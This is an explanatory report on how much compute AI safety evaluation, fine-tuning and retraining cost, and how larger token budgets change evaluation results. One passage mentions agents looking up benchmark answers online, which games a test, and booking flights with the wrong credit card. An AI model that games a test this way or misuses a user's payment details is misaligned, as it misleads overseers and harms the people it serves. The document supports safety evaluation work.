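# The compute cost of AI safety evaluation, fine-tuning and retraining, and whether it limits safety work

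## How the compute used for training, fine-tuning and testing is measured

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set them by training, in which the program processes text on specialised chips and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. Training takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, and so does running the finished model for customers. AI safety researchers test a model for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour, change it, and test it again. Each round uses chips that could otherwise be used to train a new model or serve paying customers.

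Whether compute limits safety work depends a good deal on how the compute is measured. The same project can look large compared with one total and trivial compared with another, and its relative size can differ several-fold depending on whether it is measured in dollars or arithmetic operations.

### From experiments to deployment

Long before they train a new model, researchers run experiments, mostly on smaller models, to find out which data, designs and settings are worth using in a full-sized run. They also generate synthetic data (training text written by other models) and train some models that the company never releases.

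The next step is pre-training, the first and longest stage of training itself, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text one token at a time. A token is about three quarters of an English word. Leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens over more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not reliably follow instructions.

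Post-training covers all training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning has grown quickly in recent models. Safety fine-tuning is the portion of post-training meant to change how a model behaves rather than what it can do. Developers save copies of the model during training, known as checkpoints, so that they can return to an earlier state without starting over.

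Evaluation formally comes between post-training and release, but in practice developers also test checkpoints during training and keep testing after release. Some safety evaluations are lists of questions, while others are agentic, meaning the model works through many steps with tools, for instance to try to break into a practice computer network. Once the model is deployed, each customer request uses compute. Evaluation and deployment involve the same kind of computation, because in both the model reads and writes tokens while its parameters stay fixed.

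### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

The most basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. The number of FLOP in a task is roughly the same whoever owns the chips and however well or badly they run them. A GPU-hour, one AI chip used for one hour, is the unit in which cloud companies rent compute out. To convert one into the other and then into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, use a relation that splits into two steps:

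GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

dollars = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical top speed that a job achieves. It is always well below one, because chips wait for data from memory, for other chips, or for someone to restart a crashed job. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. They assume less for reinforcement learning, because much of that work is generating text, which keeps chips less busy. They use 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix.

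Because utilisation varies, two jobs that need the same number of FLOP can differ in cost by a factor of about eight. Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At a rent of $2 per GPU-hour and 25% utilisation, a job of 10^24 FLOP on this chip needs about 1.1 million GPU-hours and costs $2.2 million. Reinforcement learning with the same number of operations costs $5.6 million at 10% utilisation and nearly $19 million at 3%.

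A chip's top speed depends on the number format. An H100, the chip that most estimates use as a reference, performs at most about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so a utilisation figure means little without the number format.

Rental prices also change over time. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), one-year H100 rentals fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024. Large buyers probably paid less. The same document shows that estimates of a company's compute can differ depending on whether they are based on power or spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 384,000 H100s at the end of 2024 based on the electrical power of its data centres, and 506,000 based on its cloud bills. For the end of 2025, the two methods gave similar figures of 1.74 million and 1.64 million. Anthropic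 reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but OpenAI estimated that Anthropic ended the year with about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity.

People outside the laboratories usually pay retail prices for model access. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million tokens written, while Meta's Muse Spark costs $1.25 and $4.25, according to Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta’s Muse*. Retail prices can be far higher than the cost of the chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At the average customer's price, an outside evaluator therefore pays nearly seven times what the same work costs Anthropic.

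Anthropic also states in the filing that customers want more compute than it has. If an hour of testing displaces an hour of sales, its cost to the company is the lost revenue, which is closer to the retail price than to the rent on the chips. Testing is therefore not necessarily seven times cheaper inside the company than outside it.

### Two approximations

Nobody needs to count operations one by one. For a model with N active parameters, two rules of thumb do most of the work:

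training on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP

processing one token afterwards takes about 2 × N FLOP

When a token passes through the model, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so N active parameters require 2N operations. Training must also work out how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations, or 4N, which brings the total to about 6N for every token of training text. Active parameters are the ones that a given token uses. Many current models contain a large number of specialised blocks and send each token through only a few of them, so N can be far smaller than the advertised size.

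Pre-training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An evaluation in which the model reads and writes a total of a billion tokens takes 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/60,000 of the pre-training compute. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes three times as much as the evaluation, or 1/20,000 of the pre-training compute. Neither fraction depends on the model's size, which outsiders seldom know. If a model is pre-trained on D tokens, fine-tuning it on d tokens takes d/D of the pre-training compute, and an evaluation of T tokens takes T/(3D).

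The rules become inaccurate in a few cases that matter for safety work. One is long contexts, because the 2N rule leaves out the work of comparing each new token with the tokens before it. The omission is negligible for a short question. In a plain design where every token attends to all earlier ones, the omitted work equals 2N once the text reaches about six times the model's internal width (the number of values that represent each token inside the model). With a width of 10,000, that happens at about 60,000 tokens, and a long agentic evaluation can go well past it. Many newer designs restrict the comparison to save compute, so they reach that point only with longer texts. Compute is also easy to miscount in agentic work. The model returns to its growing transcript at every step, and unless the software keeps the intermediate results, the model processes the same text again each time, using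 another 2N operations per token.

Reinforcement learning is the second problem, because the D in the training rule counts only the tokens that the model learns from, and reinforcement learning must first generate them. Generating a token takes 2N operations, and training on it brings the total to 8N. A discarded attempt still takes 2N operations per token but adds nothing to D. The models that grade the answers and the software environments in which the model acts use additional compute.

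Neither rule accounts for utilisation, the share of a chip's arithmetic capacity that is in use. Reading a token and writing a token both take about 2N FLOP, yet OpenAI charges five times as much for writing. Some of that difference may be a commercial decision, but writing also uses the chip less efficiently. A chip can process a long prompt in parallel but must write the answer one token at a time, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle.

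OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts or training data sizes for several of their largest models, which makes training compute harder to measure. Stanford HAI explains that Epoch AI then estimates compute from the hardware used and how long it ran. When that isn't possible either, Epoch AI uses the model's benchmark scores. Its list of large models gives a figure of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus, which is based on benchmark scores and marked as low-precision.

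### What a frontier training run costs

The best public figure for a single very large training run is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. At about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it is still the largest known run in Epoch AI's research summary, which includes data from July 2026.

These numbers imply a typical price of $2 per chip-hour and an average speed of about 565 trillion operations per second per chip. That speed is suspiciously high if the training used 16-bit numbers (57% of an H100's peak), but not if it used 8-bit numbers (29%). Parekh, in the newsletter *AI*, passes on a report that xAI's Colossus 1 cluster ran at only 11% utilisation while training Grok models, against 40% or more at competitors. The report is second-hand and does not name the run, but if it applies to Grok 4, the same chip-hours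 would have yielded about a fifth as many operations at 16-bit precision, with no change to the dollar estimate. The whole calculation is very uncertain because Epoch derived the chip-hours from what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and from assumptions about how far xAI scaled up.

Stronger models have appeared since, but without comparable figures. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive run to date using Epoch's database, and in July 2026 that cost was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI found that the hardware and energy cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Half a billion dollars is therefore a dated but defensible figure for a frontier run, and a cost of a billion or more in late 2026 would not be surprising.

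Compute figures do not include staff costs. When Epoch added up the full development cost of GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and other key models, including experiments and salaries, research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the total and energy for 2 to 6%.

### Compared with what?

The compute used for safety work can be compared with three totals. The smallest is the final training run, which includes the pre-training and post-training that produce one released model. This is what people usually mean when they talk about the cost of a model. R&D compute is larger and covers everything a developer uses to build models, including experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. The largest total is all compute, which also includes the compute used to serve customers.

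Companies rarely publish how much of their R&D compute spending goes to the final training runs of released models. But two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Since both had published most of their models, Denain and Wu could estimate each model's training compute, convert it into dollars and compare it with the disclosed spending. They matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, because a company pays for compute months before a release. Where utilisation, rental price or training compute was uncertain, they ran 50,000 simulated draws over the plausible range. For OpenAI they relied on an earlier Epoch estimate, which put R&D compute in 2024 at about $5 billion and the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5 at about $500 million.

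| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share that went to final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The individual percentages are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4 to 23.5%. Denain and Wu regard this as a lower bound because the research behind Hailuo remains in the total. A separate Epoch AI breakdown of company spending puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than the study's figure for twelve months. The two figures are unlikely to both be right unless they count different things.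 Z.ai's total includes only fees to outside providers, not the hardware it owns, so the true share is probably somewhat lower than 12.3%.

All three shares also measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a carefully prepared final run, with more failed jobs and idle hours, so final runs would make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Three companies is also a small sample. Denain and Wu consider whether firms behind the frontier can skip much of the experimentation and devote more of their compute to final runs. MiniMax fits that idea but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu leave the question open.

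The main finding is more reliable than the individual estimates behind it. Final runs would make up most of the spending only if the estimate for MiniMax were too low by a factor of more than two, and those for Z.ai and OpenAI by factors of four and five.

OpenAI in 2024 is the only case with public estimates for all three totals: roughly $500 million for final training runs, $5 billion for R&D compute, and $6.8 billion for all cloud compute. The last figure comes from press reports that Epoch AI uses. A hypothetical safety programme there that used $50 million of compute would equal 10% of the total for final runs, 1% of R&D compute and 0.7% of all cloud compute, so a critic and a defender of the company could each cite an accurate percentage that suited their argument.

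The largest errors can come from confusing the compute used for the final training run with R&D compute, which is four to ten times as large. Total compute was only about 1.4 times R&D compute at OpenAI in 2024, and 1.7 times at Anthropic in 2025 if the press figures that Epoch AI uses for Anthropic are correct. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute bill was $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware attributes at least $5.93 billion of that to training, research and internal use, so the ratio was at most 1.5.

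Safety work is also spread across these totals. Under Denain and Wu's definition, the safety fine-tuning of a released model is part of its final run. Tests of the finished model and discarded fine-tuning attempts would fall under the rest of R&D, and software that monitors customers' conversations would presumably fall under serving. Because some safety spending falls outside the final run, the total could in principle exceed 100% of the final run's cost.

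The right total to compare against depends on the question. The final training run is the natural comparison for judging whether one more round of testing adds noticeably to the compute a model requires. A company's priorities are better judged against its R&D compute or all its compute, because the company chooses among all the uses of its chips and the final run is only one of them. Anthropic describes its compute in the filing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", which is a reason to use all compute.

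Any such share also needs a date. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A safety budget that stayed constant in dollars would have lost about half its share of the total within months.

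## What a safety evaluation costs

Most of the cost of an evaluation comes from the tokens that the model reads and writes during the test. The rest pays for grading the answers and for the machines the model works on. For one model in one set-up:

cost = tasks × attempts × (tokens per attempt × price per token + grading + machine time)

An attempt is one try at one task. Evaluators often run several attempts per task because a model rarely does exactly the same thing twice. They may also try several set-ups before they trust the result, and each set-up adds the compute for its own attempts.

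### The parts of the bill

An attempt in a question-and-answer test may use only a thousand tokens. Agentic evaluations use far more, partly because the software sends the whole transcript back to the model at every step. If an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 500 tokens, the final transcript has 100,000 tokens, but the software will have sent the model about 10 million in total. Doubling the number of steps would quadruple that total. This is why input made up about 97% of the tokens in *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on construction-finance work.

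Providers charge less for repeated text if the software has cached, or kept, the intermediate results. A full run of *CFAgentBench* uses about 10.2 million tokens and would cost about $57 with Claude Opus 4.8 before any caching discount, or $5.60 per million tokens. A blog post by Bowley (2026), *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, gives a cost of about $80 for a run of 100 million tokens with the earlier Opus 4.6, or $0.80 per million. Bowley took the figure from a paper by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. Caching probably explains most of the sevenfold difference in price per token.

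Grading takes almost no compute when a program can check the answer. Open-ended answers need a second model to judge them, and the judge can use more compute than the model being tested. In *GISTBench* (2026), a test of how well models infer users' interests, a small Llama model used 54 H100-hours to produce its answers, and a judge almost nine times its size used 108 to grade them.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with a judge model marking each attempt against about 400 criteria. For every criterion, the judge received the paper, the full marking scheme and up to ten of the agent's files, a total of about 50 million input tokens per paper. This cost $66 per paper with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. The larger o1 would have cost $830 and was barely more accurate. Human experts needed tens of hours per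 paper to do the marking.

Machine time is a minor item if the agent only needs an ordinary virtual computer, but a large one if the task requires GPUs.

Safety evaluations also require elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. A low score is reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard to get a high one, since people who want to misuse a model can try many set-ups. Scores depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and controls when it stops. In *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o won medals in 0.8%, 4.4% or 8.7% of machine-learning competitions, depending on which of three scaffolds it used. A scaffold that works well for one model may work badly for another. When Starace and colleagues stopped agents from finishing early and rewrote the prompts, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4% while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from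 21.0% to 16.1%. Trying five extra set-ups on a tenth of the tasks would add about 50% to the cost of an evaluation.

### Question lists, agents and tests that train models

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Ghosh, Mai and colleagues, 2026), written for the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study how AI systems are evaluated, collects public prices for evaluations. Lists of questions were often the cheapest type. HELM, a Stanford benchmark from 2022 with 42 sets of questions, cost between $85 and $10,926 per model at commercial prices. Running a model on 14,000 questions of a thousand tokens each takes only 0.00003% of the compute used to pre-train it on 15 trillion tokens.

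The best-documented cost figure for an agentic evaluation is for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models through the same agent benchmarks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) confirm the EvalEval account's figure of about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 per attempt, but costs varied widely between benchmarks. Running one model through a benchmark cost an average of $13 for the cheapest and more than $450 for the most expensive. The team skipped the most expensive benchmark for Claude Opus 4.1 because it expected the run to cost about $20,000.

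Ghosh and colleagues also cite a total of $46,000 from Ndzomga (2026), *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, as an independent reproduction. The total is not independent, because Ndzomga is a co-author of the original paper and used the leaderboard's own cost records, which by then included more runs.

The same tasks can cost very different amounts depending on the agent. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 33-fold spread in the cost of identical tasks from Exgentic, a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups, and attribute it to the choice of scaffold. On the leaderboard, one agent cost $171 on a web-browsing benchmark and another cost $1,577, with accuracy only two percentage points apart. Those two agents used different models as well as different scaffolds, so the ninefold gap can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. The choice of model alone can make a larger difference than either of these. In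 *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of scientific agents, the same benchmark cost $43 with the cheapest model and $3,272 with the most expensive.

Some evaluations have the agent train models, which makes GPU time a real expense. MLE-bench consists of 75 competitions from the data-science website Kaggle, and the agent gets 24 hours and one A10 GPU (a much cheaper chip than the H100) for each. Chan and colleagues report that one pass with OpenAI's o1-preview used 1,800 GPU-hours and 142.5 million tokens, but they don't give a total in dollars. Ghosh and colleagues estimate that this usage cost about $5,500, including $2,700 for the GPUs at $1.50 an hour.

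The money spent on GPUs may have made very little difference to the results. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of the competitions without a GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and these differences are too small to be meaningful. Today's agents are much stronger and may use the hardware better. The agent in *ScienceFlow* (2026) won medals in about 70% of the competitions, compared with 16.9% for o1-preview.

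The EvalEval figure of about $9,500 per agent for PaperBench is roughly right for o1. Starace and colleagues estimate that a 12-hour attempt by o1 costs $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. Grading adds $1,320, and 240 hours on an A10 add a few hundred dollars. The cost of running the agent is out of date, though. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports average costs of $4.90 to $54.90 per paper for newer agents. At those prices, grading a paper with the original judge, at $66, would cost more than running the agent.

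In a few fields, testing a model design takes far more compute than training it once. Evaluating one new design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, requires 80 training runs of 12 hours each. The Well is unrelated to AI safety, and large language models are not tested this way because their training is too expensive to repeat for a test.

### Which of these tests measure danger

Most published costs are for capability tests. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers coding, web browsing, science and customer service, but not cybersecurity. It also produced some safety evidence as a by-product. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the transcripts and found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card and looking up benchmark answers online.

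PaperBench and MLE-bench are harder to classify. OpenAI researchers built both and proposed them as measures of autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their concern is that a model able to do AI research on its own could speed up AI development faster than people can check the results. The tests measure only how well a model does machine-learning work, so the danger has to be inferred from the score. RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks from the independent evaluator METR, has a similar purpose. Ghosh and colleagues put one pass at $140 to $840 of GPU time, which doesn't include the cost of the 71 attempts by human experts that RE-Bench needed for comparison.

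AISI tests dangerous capabilities directly and has published some costs. On cyberattack tasks, it allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and paid about $10 on average and never more than $60. Another AISI test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI gave each of the strongest models ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. At Bowley's figure of $80 per attempt, ten attempts by Opus 4.6 cost about $800. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the attack, cost five times as much per token, so its ten attempts would have cost around $4,000 if it used its tokens in a similar way. Even this test used at most a billion tokens per model, or 0.002% of the pre-training compute of a model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

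| Evaluation | What the price covers | Cost | What it measures | Source of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One model, 42 sets of questions | $85 to $10,926 | Mostly capability | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | One agent, seven of the nine benchmarks | about $800 (median) | Capability | Ndzomga |
| MLE-bench | One agent, 75 competitions | about $5,500 | Capability relevant to danger | Ghosh and colleagues |
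| PaperBench | One agent, 20 papers | about $9,500 | Capability relevant to danger | Ghosh and colleagues |
| The Last Ones | Opus 4.6, ten attempts | about $800 | Dangerous capability | Calculated from Bowley |

Automated behavioural audits look for unwanted tendencies rather than dangerous abilities. In Petri, Anthropic's (2025) open-source tool, an auditor model invents a situation and converses with the target model, and a judge model scores the transcript. Each audit therefore requires running three models. Anthropic used 111 starting instructions on 14 target models. According to *Running Audits*, Meridian Labs' guide to the tool, the maximum number of turns is one of the main settings that affect cost.

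Suppose an audit has 20 turns of a thousand tokens each, the auditor and the target both reread the conversation at every turn, and the judge reads it once. By the formula, that comes to about 440,000 tokens per audit, or 49 million for all 111 instructions. At the Opus 4.8 prices above, the audits would cost around $300 per target model before caching. Longer conversations with simulated tools would cost considerably more.

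Human uplift trials compare how well people perform with and without access to a model, for example on laboratory tasks relevant to biological weapons. The main expenses are participants' time, supervision and laboratory space, and the trials use little compute. If a hundred participants each used five million tokens, the trial would use 500 million, half the combined limit for one model's ten attempts at The Last Ones.

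### Testing on fewer tasks

The simplest way to save money is to drop tasks that do little to distinguish models by ability. If a fraction p of models can solve a task, the information it gives about differences in ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when half of them succeed. A task that only 5% can solve gives about a fifth of that maximum.

Evaluators can remove nearly all the questions from a long list because so many are redundant. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) often cut HELM's computation by a factor of 100 or more with little loss of reliability, and Ghosh and colleagues give a range of 100 to 200. The procedure first tests every model with little computation, then uses more only on the leading ones. Another project shortened a list of 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

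Agentic benchmarks offer smaller savings because they have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and the results depend on the scaffold as well as the model. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44 to 70% of the tasks, making the tests 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller, slightly less than the 2 to 3.5 times in the EvalEval account. The shorter tests ranked agents almost as the full ones did but were much worse at predicting scores. The best selection methods explained 90% of the variation in full scores for new agents in general, but only 65% when the agents used an unfamiliar scaffold.

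A ranking does not help a safety team that has to decide whether a model can carry out a network attack at all. Ndzomga advises against using the shorter tests for claims about absolute capability. The filter would also remove tasks the team needs. Before Mythos Preview, no model had completed The Last Ones, so the filter would have dropped full completion because its pass rate was zero.

Hard tasks also account for much of the cost. Running nine models on *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of formal mathematics, cost $125,606, and 61.8% of that went to failed attempts. The 59 tasks that no model solved cost nearly $30,000. An agent can stop once it solves a task, but otherwise it may keep trying until its budget runs out. If dangerous-capability tests work the same way, it costs more to test a model that lacks a dangerous capability than one that has it.

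Evaluators can also simplify the tasks. In a lighter version of PaperBench, agents write code but don't have to run it, which cuts the cost to about $4,200. But o1's scores on the two versions correlate at only 0.48, so the cheaper test is a poor substitute for the full one. Ghosh and colleagues would rather evaluators shared full transcripts, so that others don't have to pay for the same runs. Sharing seems sensible for ordinary benchmarks but harder to do for tests whose transcripts might help someone attack a network.

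### Repeats and checkpoints

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran each combination of model and set-up once. Ghosh and colleagues calculate that running each one eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Eight runs of PaperBench would cost more than $75,000 for a single agent.

Spending more to repeat each task makes the score more precise. On a benchmark of 50 tasks with one attempt each, luck alone can give a standard error of up to seven percentage points, which makes it hard to choose between two versions of a fix. Eight attempts per task reduce this to at most 2.5 points. Repeats also show whether a model is consistent. In *CFAgentBench*, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded on 67% of single attempts but succeeded on all five attempts for only 38% of tasks.

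For dangerous capabilities, a single success may be enough to cause concern. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, an evaluation with one attempt would have missed the ability 70% of the time, and an evaluation with three attempts would have missed it about a third of the time.

Rare misbehaviour is even harder to find. If a model does something harmful once in a thousand attempts, evaluators need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testing for one fault in one situation then takes only about 3 million tokens if each attempt uses a thousand, but about 30 billion if each uses 10 million.

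Developers who test a model during training pay for the evaluation again at every checkpoint. Research on training can involve many checkpoints. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) used between 61 and 94 for each of six models, and the Pythia project released 154 for each of its small models. Ghosh and colleagues quote Perlitz and colleagues as saying that testing checkpoints can cost more than pre-training.

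A rough calculation supports the remark, at least for the evaluation methods of the time. Running a 13-billion-parameter model through HELM could take up to 1,000 GPU-hours, according to IBM figures in the EvalEval account, so evaluating 154 checkpoints could take up to 154,000 GPU-hours. Training such a model on 300 billion tokens would take roughly 50,000 to 80,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100, the standard chip when HELM came out.

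Testing is less likely to exceed training when both are measured in FLOP. It takes more operations than training only if the number of checkpoints times the tokens per test exceeds three times the training tokens. With 154 checkpoints and 300 billion training tokens, each test would need nearly 6 billion tokens, more than twice what the Holistic Agent Leaderboard used for all its models together. Small models are more likely to cross this threshold, mainly because developers often train them on less text while the test stays the same length.

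### A worked example

Consider a large model trained on 15 trillion tokens. A safety team tests it on 200 agentic tasks, with 10 attempts at each and 10 million tokens per attempt. By the rule from the previous section, an evaluation of T tokens takes T/(3D) of the compute for pre-training on D tokens:

T = 200 × 10 × 10 million = 20 billion tokens

T/(3D) = 20 billion ÷ (3 × 15 trillion) ≈ 0.04%

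Repeating the evaluation at 20 checkpoints would bring the total to about 0.9% of the final training run's compute. This is a generous amount of testing, since the 20 billion tokens for a single checkpoint are eight times what the Holistic Agent Leaderboard used for nine models. R&D compute is roughly four to ten times that of the final training run, so all 20 rounds would take at most about 0.2% of R&D compute.

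The figure would be higher if it included several things the example leaves out. One is utilisation. If pre-training runs at 25% utilisation and the evaluation at 5%, the evaluation's share of GPU-hours is five times as large, at 0.2% for one round and 4.4% for 20. The example also omits the judge, any GPUs that the tasks require, failed runs and the extra set-ups for elicitation. It covers only one evaluation, but a developer may need separate ones for cyberattacks, biology, autonomy and deception. Running ten evaluations of this size at every checkpoint would take about 9% of pre-training compute, or 44% at the lower utilisation. Token budgets are also rising, and the ratio rises in proportion to the tokens used. AISI already allows 100 million tokens per attempt in its network simulations, compared with 2.5 million on narrower tasks.

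Caching, by contrast, reduces the compute needed. If the 10 million tokens per attempt are mostly the same transcript sent repeatedly, as in the 200-step agent above, the model may need to process only about 100,000 new tokens. The evaluation would then take as little as a hundredth of the calculated compute, not counting the work of comparing new tokens with old ones.

One round would cost an outside evaluator about $16,000 at $0.80 per million tokens, the rate implied by Bowley's figure, or $112,000 at the Opus 4.8 list price without caching. Neither amount includes pay for the staff who write the tasks. For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues spent several weeks per paper preparing the marking scheme, with help from one of the paper's authors.

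## Why evaluation costs rise as models improve

Evaluations usually set a token budget, the most tokens a model may use on one attempt. The exact budget hardly mattered for early agents, which lost track of their own work, failed to recover from mistakes and soon stopped making progress. A larger budget mostly just added to the cost. Newer agents can switch to another approach when one fails, and can keep doing so for tens of millions of tokens. If an agent runs out of budget before it succeeds, the evaluation records a failure that is indistinguishable from that of a model that could never have solved the task.

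A low score can mean that a model lacks a capability or that it had too few tokens to show it. Evaluators can only tell which by paying for longer attempts. As models get better at using tokens, evaluators have to buy more of them before a low score is reassuring.

### What larger budgets revealed

The clearest evidence comes from cyberattack tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) described tests that AISI and the security company Irregular each ran on their own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used a form of compaction, replacing older parts of the transcript with a summary so that the model could keep working once its context window was full. The newest models tested, from November 2025, productively used budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only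 when they had more than 10 million tokens.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore improves the success rate about as much as going from 1 to 2 million, but takes 25 times as many extra tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later post from 2026, expresses the effect in time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that it has an 80% chance of completing. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the strongest models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Progress also appeared faster at the larger budget, where the fitted trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper. AISI had earlier estimated, at 2.5 million tokens, that horizons doubled every 4.7 months.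 If that trend were 60% steeper, they would double about every 2.9 months, though the two estimates cover different periods.

Lyptus Research, a separate group, saw a similar effect. When it raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens, the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

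The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explained in May 2026 that the longest task in the suite takes a human 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI kept the cap that low to compare models over time, and wrote that without it horizons would become "impossible to calculate". The later post can still give a figure because its statistical fit stays finite even when a model solves nearly every task, so the figure probably depends a good deal on the fit's assumptions.

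### Where extra tokens help and where they don't

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the later post, covers more than hacking. It tests six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five public benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold throughout, and reuses AISI's cyber results, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. Each model made five attempts per task in each of two conditions. In one, it learned whether each answer it submitted was correct, and in the other it learned only that its answer had been saved. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and its best one counted.

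| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
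| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. Tokens also matter on the software benchmarks, despite the small gains there. Evaluators already use large budgets for these tests, and AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%.

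HealthBench is the exception. All six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, and a budget 625 times as large added almost nothing. AISI explains that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model answering a medical question without tools cannot run such checks. McFadyen and colleagues add that the scaffold or the grading model could also be responsible. They also found that models often reached a good answer and then made it worse in later submissions, which suggests that the models had trouble recognising their best answer.

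Feedback also affects how much a larger budget helps. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model learned whether its answers were right and 8.3 points when it did not. An attacker breaking into a network gets such feedback from the network, so high-budget scores are a reasonable guide to hacking ability. They are a weaker guide to ability in fields where mistakes show up only much later or in a laboratory.

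### Longer tasks need more tokens

The longest tasks are the first to suffer from a tight budget. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, found the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved each one, and compared that with the time a human needs. The result was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^a, with a between 0.7 and 1.0

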